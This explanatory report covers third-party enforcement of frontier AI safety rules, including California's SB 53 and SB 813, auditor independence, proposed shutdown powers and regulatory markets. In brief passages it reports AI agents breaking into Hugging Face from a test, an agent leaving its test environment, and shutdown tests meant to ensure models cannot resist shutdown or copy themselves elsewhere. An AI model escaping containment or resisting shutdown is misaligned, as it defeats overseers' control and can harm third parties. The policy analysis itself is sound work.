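# Third-party enforcement of AI safety rules and its effect on governments' own capacity

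## What is third-party enforcement, and what is domestic capacity?

In third-party enforcement, a body that is neither the government nor the regulated company helps apply the government's rules. Food safety and finance rely on such bodies. In artificial intelligence, the main candidates are private auditors, the companies that rent out computing power, and international organisations. The rules at issue apply mostly to frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. A government that hands over some of this work will probably get more checking done than it could alone, but it may or may not learn to do the checking itself.

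In the United States, outside checking of AI models is growing while the government's own testing body has become less public about its work. On 3 December 2026 the White House said that six companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) had agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month to monitor model safety, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). All six had signed a voluntary accord with the administration. The government's testing body is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a division of the Commerce Department. According to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), the centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. Logan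 Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology nonprofit, asked the reporter what role government testing plays once the companies hire their own evaluators.

### The six steps of enforcement

Enforcement involves several jobs, and an outsider can take over some of them much more easily than others. Someone has to set the standard, get access to the model, test it, judge the result, penalize a company that fails, and hear the company's appeal.

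Suppose a company named Norfield has trained a model named Larch and wants to sell it in a country whose law forbids the release of any AI model that gives "serious assistance" to a cyberattack. That phrase is too vague to test, so someone has to turn it into a numerical threshold. For example, Larch might fail if, with its safeguards on, it breaks into a defended practice network in more than 5% of attempts. An auditor or an international body could draft that threshold, but only the country's legislature, or an agency it has empowered, can make it binding.

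Testers next need more access to Larch than the public version gives, because they also want to know what the model could do for an attacker who had got round the safeguards. When OpenAI arranged outside tests of GPT-5, it supplied early checkpoints (saved versions of a model still in development), some of its own evaluation results, and versions with fewer safeguards. Norfield does the same and allows ten days, which is within the range of real practice. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* lists eight days for the biosecurity testers SecureBio with GPT-5.5 and two weeks for the evaluator METR with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The UK AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, got Claude Sonnet 4.5 seven days before its launch.

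The testers run their twenty attempts. Larch breaks in nine times with the safeguards off and once with them on. So Larch passes, except that on the last afternoon one tester found a way of phrasing requests that got past the safeguards twice, and she had no time to repeat it under proper conditions. Someone now has to judge whether those two break-ins should count, and whether ten more days would have turned up five more. The auditor can offer an opinion, but somebody in the government has to decide how much weight to give it, unless the law makes the auditor's certificate final.

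If the agency decides that Larch fails, it can block the release and fine Norfield. Fining a company is a power of the state, and so is the kind of lawsuit that California filed against OpenAI in November 2026. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the suit was over what the state's attorney general called a "loss of control" in 80 incidents. Outsiders can also apply some pressure. An auditor can withhold a certificate, and a compute provider (a company that rents out the computing power in data centres on which models train and run) can stop serving a customer. But testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", says Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology in Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). If Norfield appeals on the ground that the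 two extra break-ins broke the test protocol, someone other than the people who ran the test has to hear the appeal.

The table lists what each kind of outsider could do about Larch in principle. Judging how well they do any of it in practice requires evidence.

| Step | Private auditor | Compute provider | International body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set the standard | Can draft a test, cannot make it binding | Can write conditions into its rental contracts | Can write a common standard for states to adopt |
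| Obtain access | Through a contract with the developer, or a right under the law | Knows who rents how much computing power; ordinarily knows little of what the model can do | Only where states or the developer consent |
| Test | Yes; this is its main work | Can estimate the size of a training run, which is a poor guide to behaviour | Yes, if it has the staff and equipment |
| Judge the result | Can give an opinion | Can decide whether a customer broke the contract | Can give a finding to its member states |
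| Impose a sanction | Can withhold a certificate | Can cut off service | Can withdraw a certification or report to members |
| Hear appeals | Can reconsider its own finding | Can handle a customer's complaint | Can convene a panel, if states accept its authority |

Unlike the others, the compute provider can do very little of the testing, but its sanction could stop Larch within hours, faster than a court could.

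### Regulators, intermediaries and targets

*Theorizing Regulatory Intermediaries* (Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal, 2017) presents a general political science model of such arrangements. The model, abbreviated to RIT, adds an intermediary to the usual two parties, the regulator and the target. In the example, the agency is the regulator, the auditor is the intermediary and Norfield is the target. The paper defines an intermediary as any actor that works with a regulator, directly or indirectly, to affect the target's behaviour. This definition is deliberately broad and includes commercial certifiers, campaigning organisations, international bodies and even other states. A regulator that bases its decision on a foreign regulator's assessment (a practice known as reliance) therefore also has an intermediary.

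According to Abbott and colleagues, regulators bring in intermediaries to provide things they lack or could supply only at greater cost: the operational capacity to do work in the field, expertise, independence, and legitimacy in the eyes of those affected. Intermediaries can also form chains. The US Food and Drug Administration has too few inspectors for imported food, so it enlists independent bodies to accredit private auditors, who then monitor the imports. Auditors who apply a rule many times learn where it is ambiguous and can tell the regulator. They can also come to know so much more than the official rule-makers that the rule-makers follow their lead, which Abbott and colleagues class as a form of capture.

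The model is limited as an account of domestic capacity because it doesn't distinguish the abilities a regulator has from those it can call on. It treats a regulator that engages a capable intermediary as having expanded its capacity. That is right for getting Larch tested, but the distinction matters when the auditor triples its price, closes, or makes a mistake that only another expert would notice.

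*Enriching the RIT Framework* (2017), a companion article by the same three scholars, stresses how intermediaries are selected, and by whom. On 16 November 2026, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside research groups, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI chose all four. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), in many cases it also approves the individual team members and can choose which staff they speak to. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, calls the partners credible and the investigations valuable, but says the access falls short of what OpenAI's chief executive pledged in September. In the RIT model's terms, this arrangement has an intermediary and a target, but hardly a regulator. OpenAI ties the work to the White House accord,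 but signing that was voluntary. The four groups are evaluators, organisations that test AI models for dangerous capabilities or behaviour. They would become outside enforcers in the full sense if a government rule backed their work, as one does for the independent verification organizations of California's SB 813, private bodies that the state designates to assess AI systems.

### Testing a model and auditing a company

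Larch's ten days of testing answered a question about one model, but did not show whether Norfield's engineers use a copy without safeguards for their own research, whether a thief could steal the model, or who in the company can overrule the safety team. Finding that out requires an audit, which examines whether a company's systems and practices meet a standard or its own commitments.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) define four terms in *Frontier AI Auditing*. Verification means confirming that a specific claim is true, such as the amount of computing power a company says it used for training. Evaluation means measuring or analysing the properties of a model, a system or the organisation that runs it. An assessment involves one or both, and an audit is a systematic assessment that gives other people assurance. They warn that a sound test of one component can still lead to a wrong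 conclusion about the company, since a model can cause harm even if it is never released. They also grade audits on four levels of assurance. The lowest, a time-limited system audit that relies heavily on the company's own statements, matches the best current practice. At the highest, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but Brundage and colleagues concede that the top two levels are not yet feasible. A government that receives an audit therefore needs to know which level of assurance it provides.

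Assessments also differ in whose methods the assessor uses. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, describes confirmatory and robustness assessments in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). In a confirmatory assessment, outsiders check the developer's work. They may re-run its tests, review whether the tests measure the right thing, or trace the reasoning from the results to the claim that the model is safe. In a robustness assessment, outsiders bring their own methods, including deliberate attempts to break the safeguards. OpenAI's November agreements include both kinds. ITPro reports that Transluce is to look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment evaluations, while Apollo Research is to find out whether the models could covertly work against their developers' intentions.

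A confirmatory report on Larch could be accurate in every line and still miss the danger, if Norfield's own tests never included the phrasing that got past the safeguards. Independent methods have a better chance of finding it. They also leave the government with a new problem, because it must now decide whether the assessor's methods were any good, and there are few agreed standards to compare them with. The Frontier Model Forum lists a further use of outsiders, supplementing a developer's own expertise, and this strengthens the company's ability to assess its models without necessarily teaching any government anything. (The Forum's report expressly leaves out auditing and regulatory compliance, so it is a guide to what developers find useful, and regulators may want something else.)

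### The parts of domestic capacity

Domestic capacity is a jurisdiction's own ability to apply its rules. It has six parts: staff, expertise, access to information, legal powers, money, and the competence to judge the work of others. An agency can have some of these and lack others. To test Larch without Norfield's cooperation, for example, an agency needs both the legal power to demand a copy and engineers who know how to test it.

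Measures of capacity mostly rely on signs that an outsider can verify. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) includes among its criteria a permanent body or post responsible for AI, a public budget, and an inspection report published since 2024 on the government's AI governance or use. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) rates a policy higher if it gives the oversight body a defined mandate and dedicated funding and requires technical, legal and ethical expertise. These signs are reasonable to count because nobody can observe an ability directly, but most of them are inputs. CAISSI, for example, would have earned credit for existing and having an appropriation even during the months when it had no permanent head and published nothing.

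An agency can have everything else it needs and still lack the competence to judge. Banking is the standard cautionary example. Basel II, an international accord on how much capital banks must hold, required large banks to disclose their internal risk models and show that they complied. Regulators had the legal powers and the disclosures, but according to *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (2026), they systematically lacked the technical capacity to tell whether the models did what the banks claimed, and the consequences became visible in the financial crisis of 2008. The crisis had other causes as well, so the case shows that this gap can exist but is weaker evidence of how much damage it did.

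Something similar could happen with reports on AI. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, three outside researchers investigated. They had six days on site in total, Mother Jones reports, and so much material to review that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote afterwards that these agents' outputs were often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". The researchers were candid about this, but an official reading their findings still has to work out which conclusions hold up despite it, and a less candid report would make that harder.

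*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) uses a distinction from the sociologists Collins and Evans between the expertise to converse credibly with specialists and the expertise to do the work oneself. It argues that AI governance today relies on the first kind, which starts to become inadequate as systems become more capable and harder to understand. If so, a government may need at least a few people who have run tests themselves so that it can supervise the many who run tests for it.

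Governments that rely on private auditors still need capacity of their own. Brundage and colleagues favour private auditors because most governments struggle to recruit and keep enough specialists, but they still expect governments to set minimum requirements for auditors' competence, accredit or supervise them, and punish negligent audits. A government could hire another outsider to judge the auditors, but someone would then have to judge that outsider.

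### Build, substitute and displace

An outside enforcer builds capacity if, some years later, the government has more of it (C₁) than it would have had by that date without the enforcer (C₀). It displaces capacity if C₁ is less than C₀. Comparing C₁ with the government's past capacity can give the wrong answer, because its capacity might have changed without the enforcer.

Suppose the agency in the Larch example has eight people who can judge a cyberattack test when it first hires an auditor, and twelve five years later. The auditor's effect is the difference between those twelve and C₀, the number the agency would have had without the auditor. If the agency would have had to train twenty, the auditor displaced eight. If the finance ministry would have cut the team to five, the auditor added seven. Nobody ever observes C₀, which makes evidence scarce and comparisons with other countries and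 industries especially important. Capacity also covers several skills that a single number can't show separately, since the agency's lawyers may learn to write excellent audit contracts in the same years that its last engineer leaves.

A third party substitutes for the government when it does a task in the government's place, whether C₁ ends up higher than, lower than or equal to C₀. An auditor that tests Larch for the agency is a substitute at the testing step. The auditor may also build capacity, if agency staff sit beside the testers and learn, or displace capacity, if the agency closes a laboratory it would otherwise have kept.

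Third-party enforcement may also leave domestic capacity unchanged and still be a gain. Imagine an island state of 300,000 people with two officials for all digital policy. Its electricity company wants to use Larch. The state has no testing laboratory, no plan for one and no realistic way to pay for one, so its own capacity to test frontier models is zero with or without outside help. An international body tests Larch and gives the two officials its findings. The island has lost no capacity that it had or would have had, and it now knows something about the model that will help run its power grid.

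The example assumes that no domestic capacity would have formed. A government that wants to save money or an auditor that wants the contract has an incentive to believe this. The assumption is plausible for the island but much less so for the United States, because CAISI already exists and Britain, with far fewer frontier developers, gives its counterpart about eight times as much funding.

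## What do the new American laws give private auditors to do, and what do they leave to the state?

Most of the new American rules on private AI auditors don't require any company to hire one. California now regulates who may audit AI companies, but audits there are voluntary. Illinois will make them compulsory from 2028. The laws leave state officials to read what companies report, decide which auditors are competent, and take companies to court. Officials don't have to test models themselves, but they probably can't assess the reports or the auditors well without a few staff who have done such testing.

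### Company reports under SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they handle catastrophic risks. Under state law, a risk is catastrophic if a single event could kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in theft or property damage through a cyberattack or an autonomous system.

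The company must report a serious incident to California's disaster agency, the Office of Emergency Services. According to an analysis by the State Assembly's privacy committee, it has 15 days to do so, but if the threat is imminent, it must report to law enforcement within 24 hours.

Suppose Norfield, the developer in the earlier example, is headquartered in San Francisco. Norfield would set its own limit on how often Larch may break into a practice network, run the test, and decide whether Larch had passed. It would probably not have to report the two break-ins on the last afternoon as an incident, since they hurt nobody and touched nothing outside the practice network. If Norfield ignored its own framework, the Attorney General could seek a civil penalty, but only after someone noticed the violation. The developer therefore carries out the first four steps of enforcement, while the state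 reads reports and occasionally sues.

An earlier version of the bill would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement to address opponents' concerns, according to the Assembly's analysis.

Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report on implementing SB 53, says that under the law California trusts companies to design their own risk management but gives public bodies the means to check their claims. For those checks to work, the state still has to make good technical judgements, including which companies the law should cover, how detailed their frameworks should be, and how officials should sort incident reports. For example, an official who receives a two-page account of an agent that left its test environment has to work out whether it describes a misconfigured server or an early sign of a much more serious problem.

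Few people outside the government can help with that. According to the California Legislature's summary of SB 53, the law exempts incident reports, and reports on the risks of a developer's internal use of its models, from public-records requests. The exemption makes sense, since a report may describe a weakness that nobody has fixed yet, but it also prevents academics and journalists from catching what the Office of Emergency Services misses. The reports will mostly sit unused unless the office has staff who can understand them. Such staff could learn a lot about how frontier models fail from several years of confidential reports, and SB 53 would then build domestic capacity without any auditor.

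### Rules for the auditors: SB 813 and AB 1405

On 9 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws that regulate the auditors. AB 1405 sets up a compulsory register, and SB 813 creates a higher, voluntary tier of independent verification organizations (IVOs), an idea that draws on proposals for regulatory markets. The Government Operations Agency runs both, though until now it has had no particular role in judging AI tests.

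According to a legal guide published by Mondaq, from 1 January 2029 nobody in California may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. The term covers audits of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law. An audit of whether Norfield follows its SB 53 framework would presumably count, but a stand-alone test of how well Larch can hack might not, even though that test is harder and a bad auditor could do more harm in doing it.

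To register, an auditor files its contact details, the laws it audits against, any certifications it holds, a description of its services, and an operating procedure that refers to recognised standards. This is a filing requirement, so a mediocre auditor with tidy documents could probably meet it. The independence rules are stricter:

- An auditor may not take a job in which a financial, business or employment interest would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity.
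- It may not evaluate its own earlier work.
- It may not assign a person who was responsible for the subject of the audit at the same company within the past 12 months.

Each audit report must describe its scope, results and limitations and how the company should fix any deficiencies, and the auditor must keep the supporting documents for at least ten years. If an audited model later causes a disaster, those documents could help state investigators find out what the auditor knew. The agency can investigate a suspected breach of the rules, remove the auditor from the register and refer the case to the Attorney General. For accountants, the law has the California Board of Accountancy coordinate enforcement. The Board knows how to discipline auditors but has had little reason to learn about frontier models.

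SB 813 requires more of officials. An organisation that wants to become an IVO must demonstrate expertise in assessing AI risks and in choosing the metrics and methods for doing so, and the agency must decide whether the evidence is convincing. It must also let companies reuse earlier audits made under similar frameworks, after an analysis of the gaps between those frameworks and California's, and someone has to check that analysis. Once designated, each IVO reports every year to the agency and the legislature on its methods, governance and funding.

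Companies have one legal reason to hire an IVO. If someone sues over harm from an AI model, the fact that the developer had an audit under the statute is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. Nobody knows yet how courts will treat this. The bill's first version, reproduced with the later ones in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), offered developers much stronger protection. Private bodies designated by the Attorney General would have certified AI models, and if a certified model injured someone, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the plaintiff showed otherwise.

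The legislature also dropped a planned state commission from the bill, a change that matters more for the state's own capacity. A middle version would have founded a California AI Standards and Safety Commission to designate the IVOs, supply technical expertise and risk assessments, maintain formal links with state agencies that buy or use AI, and charge fees to cover its costs. Later versions narrowed its tasks to setting standards and criteria for auditors. The enacted version has no commission, and its official summary mentions no fees. In terms of the Larch example, the legislature kept the auditor but dropped the office where the eight people would have worked. The Government Operations Agency could still hire the same specialists, and a commission without a budget would have been worth little. But a body with its own name and fees would have been harder to neglect.

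Nine days after signing, Newsom issued executive order N-9-26, which revived parts of a bill he had vetoed in 2024 (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). The order required the agency to publish its criteria for IVOs by 1 May 2027, eight months before the statutory deadline of 1 January 2028. (The Mondaq guide gives two different dates for the opening of the auditor register, 1 May and 1 December 2027.) Newsom also asked for advice on stationing IVOs inside frontier developers and on a "kill switch" that the government could verify.

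Losing eight months matters a lot because the agency now has to set the criteria for AI evaluators before it has had much time to hire anyone who could meet them. It will probably rely on outside experts to draft the criteria, and some of the best-informed experts work for organisations that will want to apply.

### What California's November report recommends

The Government Operations Agency gave its advice in November 2026 in *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*. It consulted the Office of Emergency Services and four outside experts, including the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Alondra Nelson, a former acting head of the White House science office. The recommendations are not law, but they would change almost every step of enforcement if adopted.

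Under the present laws, Norfield can write its own standard and decline an audit. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) describes an alternative in which the state would set baseline standards and companies would have to undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. Licensed IVOs would turn the standards into test procedures, have sufficient access to the models, and give state regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which cites the Anadolu news agency.

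The last of these may do the most for the state's own capacity. An official who reads only a published summary learns what the company and the auditor were willing to print. With the full findings on Larch, she would see the nine break-ins without safeguards, the one with them, and the tester's note about the phrasing left unchecked for lack of time. After reading twenty such files from five auditors, she might begin to notice which auditors test most thoroughly. She would need time to read the files and training to understand them.

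CalMatters reports that the state would license the IVOs and could revoke the licence of any that lost its independence or technical competence. The experts also suggest that the state consider having officials assign evaluations to auditors, so that companies no longer choose their own. Rif Saurous of METR had told a California Senate hearing a month earlier that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies so that the work continues. Assignment would relieve some of that pressure. It would also give the state the new job of matching auditors' expertise to the risk being evaluated, because sending a biosecurity specialist to examine a hacking risk would spoil the evaluation.

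The emergency shutdown power is the most demanding item on the list. As UA.News describes it, officials could order a developer to halt a model if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that humans would lose control of the model. The order would take effect at once. The developer could challenge it and ask a court for a temporary injunction, but would have to comply in the meantime. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removes the threat and lift the order when the danger has passed. The Office of Emergency Services would then investigate and update its guidance.

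*كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, describes more of the proposal. Developers would prepare shutdown protocols with their cloud providers, covering how to stop training, disable autonomous agents and restrict access. Independent technical bodies would test the protocols regularly to make sure that a model could not resist a shutdown or copy parts of itself to other servers. The developer would be responsible for acting first, and the state would step in if the developer could not or would not act. The experts concede that it is hard to disable a model already running on independent servers elsewhere.

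Private auditors could do much of this work in advance, such as testing the shutdown protocol and explaining its weak points to the state. But the state is responsible for the decision in an emergency, and it would have to decide within hours, on incomplete evidence, probably while the developer's lawyers and engineers insisted that the danger was exaggerated. A wrong order could take a service away from millions of users. An official with nobody on staff who understands the evidence would have to trust either the company or the auditor, and would have no good way to choose if they disagreed.

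The report also recommends shortening the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, with 24 hours for imminent catastrophic risks. Developers would disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI research, and the state would get standby authority to cap such research. AI Special Session's *Newsom* argues that the cap should start now, and quotes the report's contrary view: "We do not recommend that the state impose a cap immediately." Standby authority is a reasonable compromise if the state can tell when to use it. The state would need people who can judge from a developer's figures how much of its research is automated, which developers themselves find difficult to measure.

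### Where the Californian proposals stand

No legislator could have introduced a bill based on these recommendations by early December. Bills from the two-year session lapsed on 30 November, as the legislative expert Chris Micheli explained in KALW's *Newsom raises possibility of calling special legislative session for wildfire liability* (2026), and legislators could not introduce new ones until 7 December. The legislature was due to hold a short organising meeting that day and then adjourn until 4 January, when Xavier Becerra succeeds Newsom as governor.

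Newsom wanted to go faster. Saxena, in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*, reported that the administration had already drafted legislation and that Newsom hoped it would pass before he left office. Micheli thought a special session in December was unlikely. On 1 December Newsom said that four lawmakers had drafted bills and that he would issue another executive order the following week so that agencies could start preparing before the bills passed. CalMatters' *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws* (2026) mentions a bill from Senator Josh Becker on the pace of AI development and another from Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, on safety standards and mandatory evaluations.

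Becerra has called the November report a starting point and promised standards, independent verification and shutdown authority. The order may therefore be a sensible head start, since an agency that begins hiring in December will be better prepared by summer than one that waits for the governor's signature. But an executive order can't create the shutdown power, which requires the legislature's approval.

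### Illinois and New York

Illinois's SB 315 introduces annual independent compliance audits beginning in 2028, according to Tam's *United States*, an overview for the law firm Baker McKenzie. This goes further than California, whose legislators avoided requiring such audits. A compliance auditor could confirm that Norfield ran every test in its framework without assessing whether the tests were any good.

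The value of these audits will depend heavily on whom Illinois accepts as an auditor. An auditor's independence is fairly easy to check from contracts and shareholdings. Competence is harder to judge, and a vague standard of qualification would leave the choice of auditor largely to the companies that pay for the audits. California has passed two statutes to deal with this problem and still has to write the criteria. Illinois could avoid setting its own criteria by accepting any IVO that California designates, but then its officials would never have to learn how to tell a good evaluator from a poor one, and Illinois would repeat any mistakes California made.

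New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The Carnegie Endowment counts it and the Illinois law among the frameworks that SB 53 inspired, and like SB 53 it relies mainly on developers' own disclosures. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, she announced that it would create an oversight office within the state's Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers. New York has therefore planned a specialised public office and no IVOs, while California has planned a specialised private profession supervised by a general-purpose agency. If the New York office gets staff who understand the models, comparing the two states will help show which approach leaves a state more capable.

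### The federal bills and the White House Accord

Congress could take much of this away from the states. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would in its original form stop states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers over how they disclose risks, report incidents or submit to outside audits. Nearly everything described above concerns these subjects. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that on 19 November Trahan published an outline of a different approach, in which federal law would override weaker state rules and leave more protective ones in force. No revised bill text had appeared by the end of the month.

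Under the first version, a state that had begun to train people to oversee audits would lose much of its reason to keep them, and the responsibility would move to a federal government whose own testing centre is small. Under the second, California and New York could keep developing their own expertise. It is uncertain whether they would do this better than the federal government, and several half-staffed state offices might well be worse than one good national office, which does not yet exist.

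A separate bill, the AI Kill Switch Act from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting the Commerce Department and intelligence officials. Penalties would reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. The bill covers systems that companies offer to others, and incidents outside structured testing. These definitions leave out cases like the Hugging Face breach in July, which began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. A department with its own engineers might have noticed this gap in the draft. Both bills will lapse in early January unless this Congress passes them.

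For now the main federal instrument is the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026. It encourages companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. The article adds that the plans for outside evaluation left open who would fund the evaluators, how much access they would get and to whom they would report. Whether the government learns anything depends on the last of these. If the auditor reports only to Norfield's board, the government may have prompted a thorough examination of Larch and still know no more about it than before.

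The table compares California's laws with the accord and the November recommendations. New York's act, if included, would look much like SB 53, and Illinois's would add a requirement that an auditor judge the company's compliance.

| Step | SB 53 (in force) | SB 813 and AB 1405 (signed, in preparation) | White House Accord (voluntary) | November 2026 recommendations (not law) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
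| Set the standard | Developer writes its own framework | Auditor chooses its methods; state sets criteria for IVOs | Developer and auditor settle it between them | State sets a baseline; IVO turns it into tests |
| Obtain access | State receives reports | Auditor, by contract with the company | Auditor, by contract with the company | IVO, by legal requirement |
| Test | Developer | Auditor, if a company hires one | Auditor | IVO, from training to deployment |
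| Judge the result | Developer, then officials who read its reports | Auditor; a court may weigh the audit in a lawsuit | Auditor gives an opinion; developer decides what to do | IVO reports its findings; officials decide |
| Impose a sanction | Attorney General seeks a civil penalty | State strikes off an auditor or ends an IVO's designation | Nobody has a legal sanction | State revokes an IVO's licence or halts a model |
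| Hear appeals | Courts | Agency still has to write its procedure for ending designations | No procedure | Courts, while the order stays in force |

The sanctions in SB 813 and AB 1405 apply to auditors. Neither law penalizes a developer for a bad audit result, although the report may hurt the developer's case in a later lawsuit.

### Staff and money

California has assigned this work to agencies but has not yet attached a visible budget to it. The California Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review (2026) put the Office of Emergency Services' 2026–27 budget at $3 billion, with 1,914 positions. But $2.4 billion of that and 641 of the positions belong to a programme that mainly handles grants and disaster funding. Another 533 people work in emergency management and 257 in public safety communications. An office this size could hire ten AI specialists without noticeably changing these totals,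 so the totals don't show whether it will do that or give the incident reports to an emergency planner who already has a full-time job.

The Government Operations Agency has the larger task, because it must establish a register, judge applicants, investigate complaints and withdraw credentials. To pay for some of this, a 2025 draft of AB 1405 from the California Legislature would have charged auditors an enrolment fee, capped at the reasonable cost of running the scheme, and put the proceeds into a dedicated fund. Such fees suit an office that files forms, but they are a poor way to fund one that employs people who could otherwise work at a frontier developer, because the first few dozen applicants would have to bear the whole cost.

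A proposed ballot measure called instead for an independent California AI Safety Commission with authority to regulate frontier companies directly. The Legislative Analyst's Office (2026), the legislature's fiscal adviser, reviewed the plan in January. Californians have proposed two dedicated public regulators since 2025, this one and the abandoned commission in SB 813.

The November report proposes a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay to auditors. The money would go to CalCompute, a public computing cluster for which SB 53 set up a planning consortium. Because the cluster is meant to support safety testing as well as research, it could eventually add to the state's capacity by giving it somewhere to repeat auditors' tests. But the surcharge would not pay for people to run those tests or interpret the results.

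Recruitment will be hard whatever the budget. Carnegie's list of contributors to *Trust but Verify* shows that six people changed employers after working on the report. One, Michael Chen, went to the Office of Emergency Services. Two joined frontier developers, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar at Anthropic and Dean Ball at OpenAI. The other three went to a philanthropic funder and a research institute.

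## How do private regulators differ from sovereign states?

A state can give orders to any company on its territory, while a private regulator has only the powers that a licence and a contract give it, and may go out of business if its clients leave. The lack of authority matters little for testing Larch, which takes skill more than authority, but a lot for stopping it. Proposals for private AI regulation therefore lend private bodies some of the state's authority and try to keep them from misusing it to please their clients.

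### Hadfield and Clark's regulatory market

In a regulatory market, the government sets required outcomes and licenses competing private regulators to achieve them. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020) proposed this for AI. It was first released in December 2019, when Jack Clark worked at OpenAI. By the time *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) revised the idea, Clark was at Anthropic, which such a scheme would regulate. Gillian Hadfield later advised California on its November report.

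The government first sets the result it wants, which can be a number, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, or a principle, such as keeping the public's confidence in road safety. Private regulators then apply for licences, and each must show that its methods produce the required result. The government licenses several of them. As a regulated company, Norfield must hire one, but it can choose which and switch later. The regulator writes detailed requirements for Norfield, monitors it, and can fine it for violations, because both the contract and the government's authorisation allow this. The government audits the private regulators, and if one performs badly, the government can attach conditions to its licence, suspend it or revoke it.

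The 2026 article keeps these steps and puts more weight on the reasons for them. Governments lack the skill to turn legal requirements into technical tests, which Hadfield and Clark call a technical deficit. Industry standards bodies have more of that skill, but nobody elected them to decide how much discrimination or danger a society should accept, which is a democratic deficit. These bodies also don't always supply the technical detail. The international standard ISO/IEC 42001, for example, tells a company to set objectives such as fairness but leaves it to work out what they mean in practice. In a regulatory market, elected governments would choose the goals and specialists would find the methods. Hadfield and Clark also expect the chance of profit to draw investors and engineers into inventing better ways to test and control AI, work they think civil servants are badly placed to do.

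One worked example from frontier AI concerns the risk that someone uses a model to make a biological weapon. The government would announce a date by which every frontier developer must hire a licensed red-teaming company, which attacks models to find their weaknesses. A panel of experts would license these companies on the general principle that their tests should warrant high confidence that a model would not help terrorists make such a weapon, even if they used the best available attacks on it. The panel might set precise numbers later, as it learned from repeated reviews.

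In this example, the government can't judge private regulators by their results, as it could by comparing how many car accidents their clients have. Ten years without a biological attack may reflect good testing or good luck. The panel would therefore have to judge the testers' methods directly, which takes nearly as much expertise as doing the tests. Hadfield and Clark concede that governments would still need more technical experts of their own and a robust budget for oversight.

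They also suggest that a regulatory market could make the government's job more manageable, because the government might oversee five or ten private regulators instead of 1,000 companies. That is a real advantage where AI is widely used, as in hiring or banking, but it mostly disappears at the frontier. Six companies signed the White House accord, so a government that licensed five private regulators would have almost as many bodies to supervise as before.

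### Ball's exchange of audits for legal protection

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) borrows heavily from Hadfield and Clark but makes the scheme voluntary. A government commission licenses several private bodies. A developer that opts in agrees to meet one body's safety and security standards, and that body audits the developer once a year. In return, the law protects the developer from tort claims (lawsuits over injury or damage) when other people misuse its model.

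Suppose a criminal uses Larch to break into a hospital's network. If Norfield has a certificate, the hospital can't recover damages from it unless Norfield was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. If Larch instead escapes from Norfield's own test environment and does the same damage by itself, the hospital can sue as before. The July breach of Hugging Face began inside OpenAI's own test, so it would presumably fall outside the protection. Ball also offers weaker versions, such as protection that stops at $500 million of property damage, or a presumption of reasonable care that the hospital could try to rebut. The first version of California's SB 813 contained such a presumption.

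Ball defends the protection by comparing AI to the telephone and electricity networks. Nobody can sue the phone company over a fraud committed by telephone. He also thinks juries without technical knowledge would set erratic standards for AI. The comparison is weaker than it looks because a phone company can do little about what callers say, while Norfield can train Larch to refuse a request for help with a cyberattack. Ball also acknowledges that many industries with this protection are among the most heavily regulated in America, whereas a developer could choose not to join his scheme.

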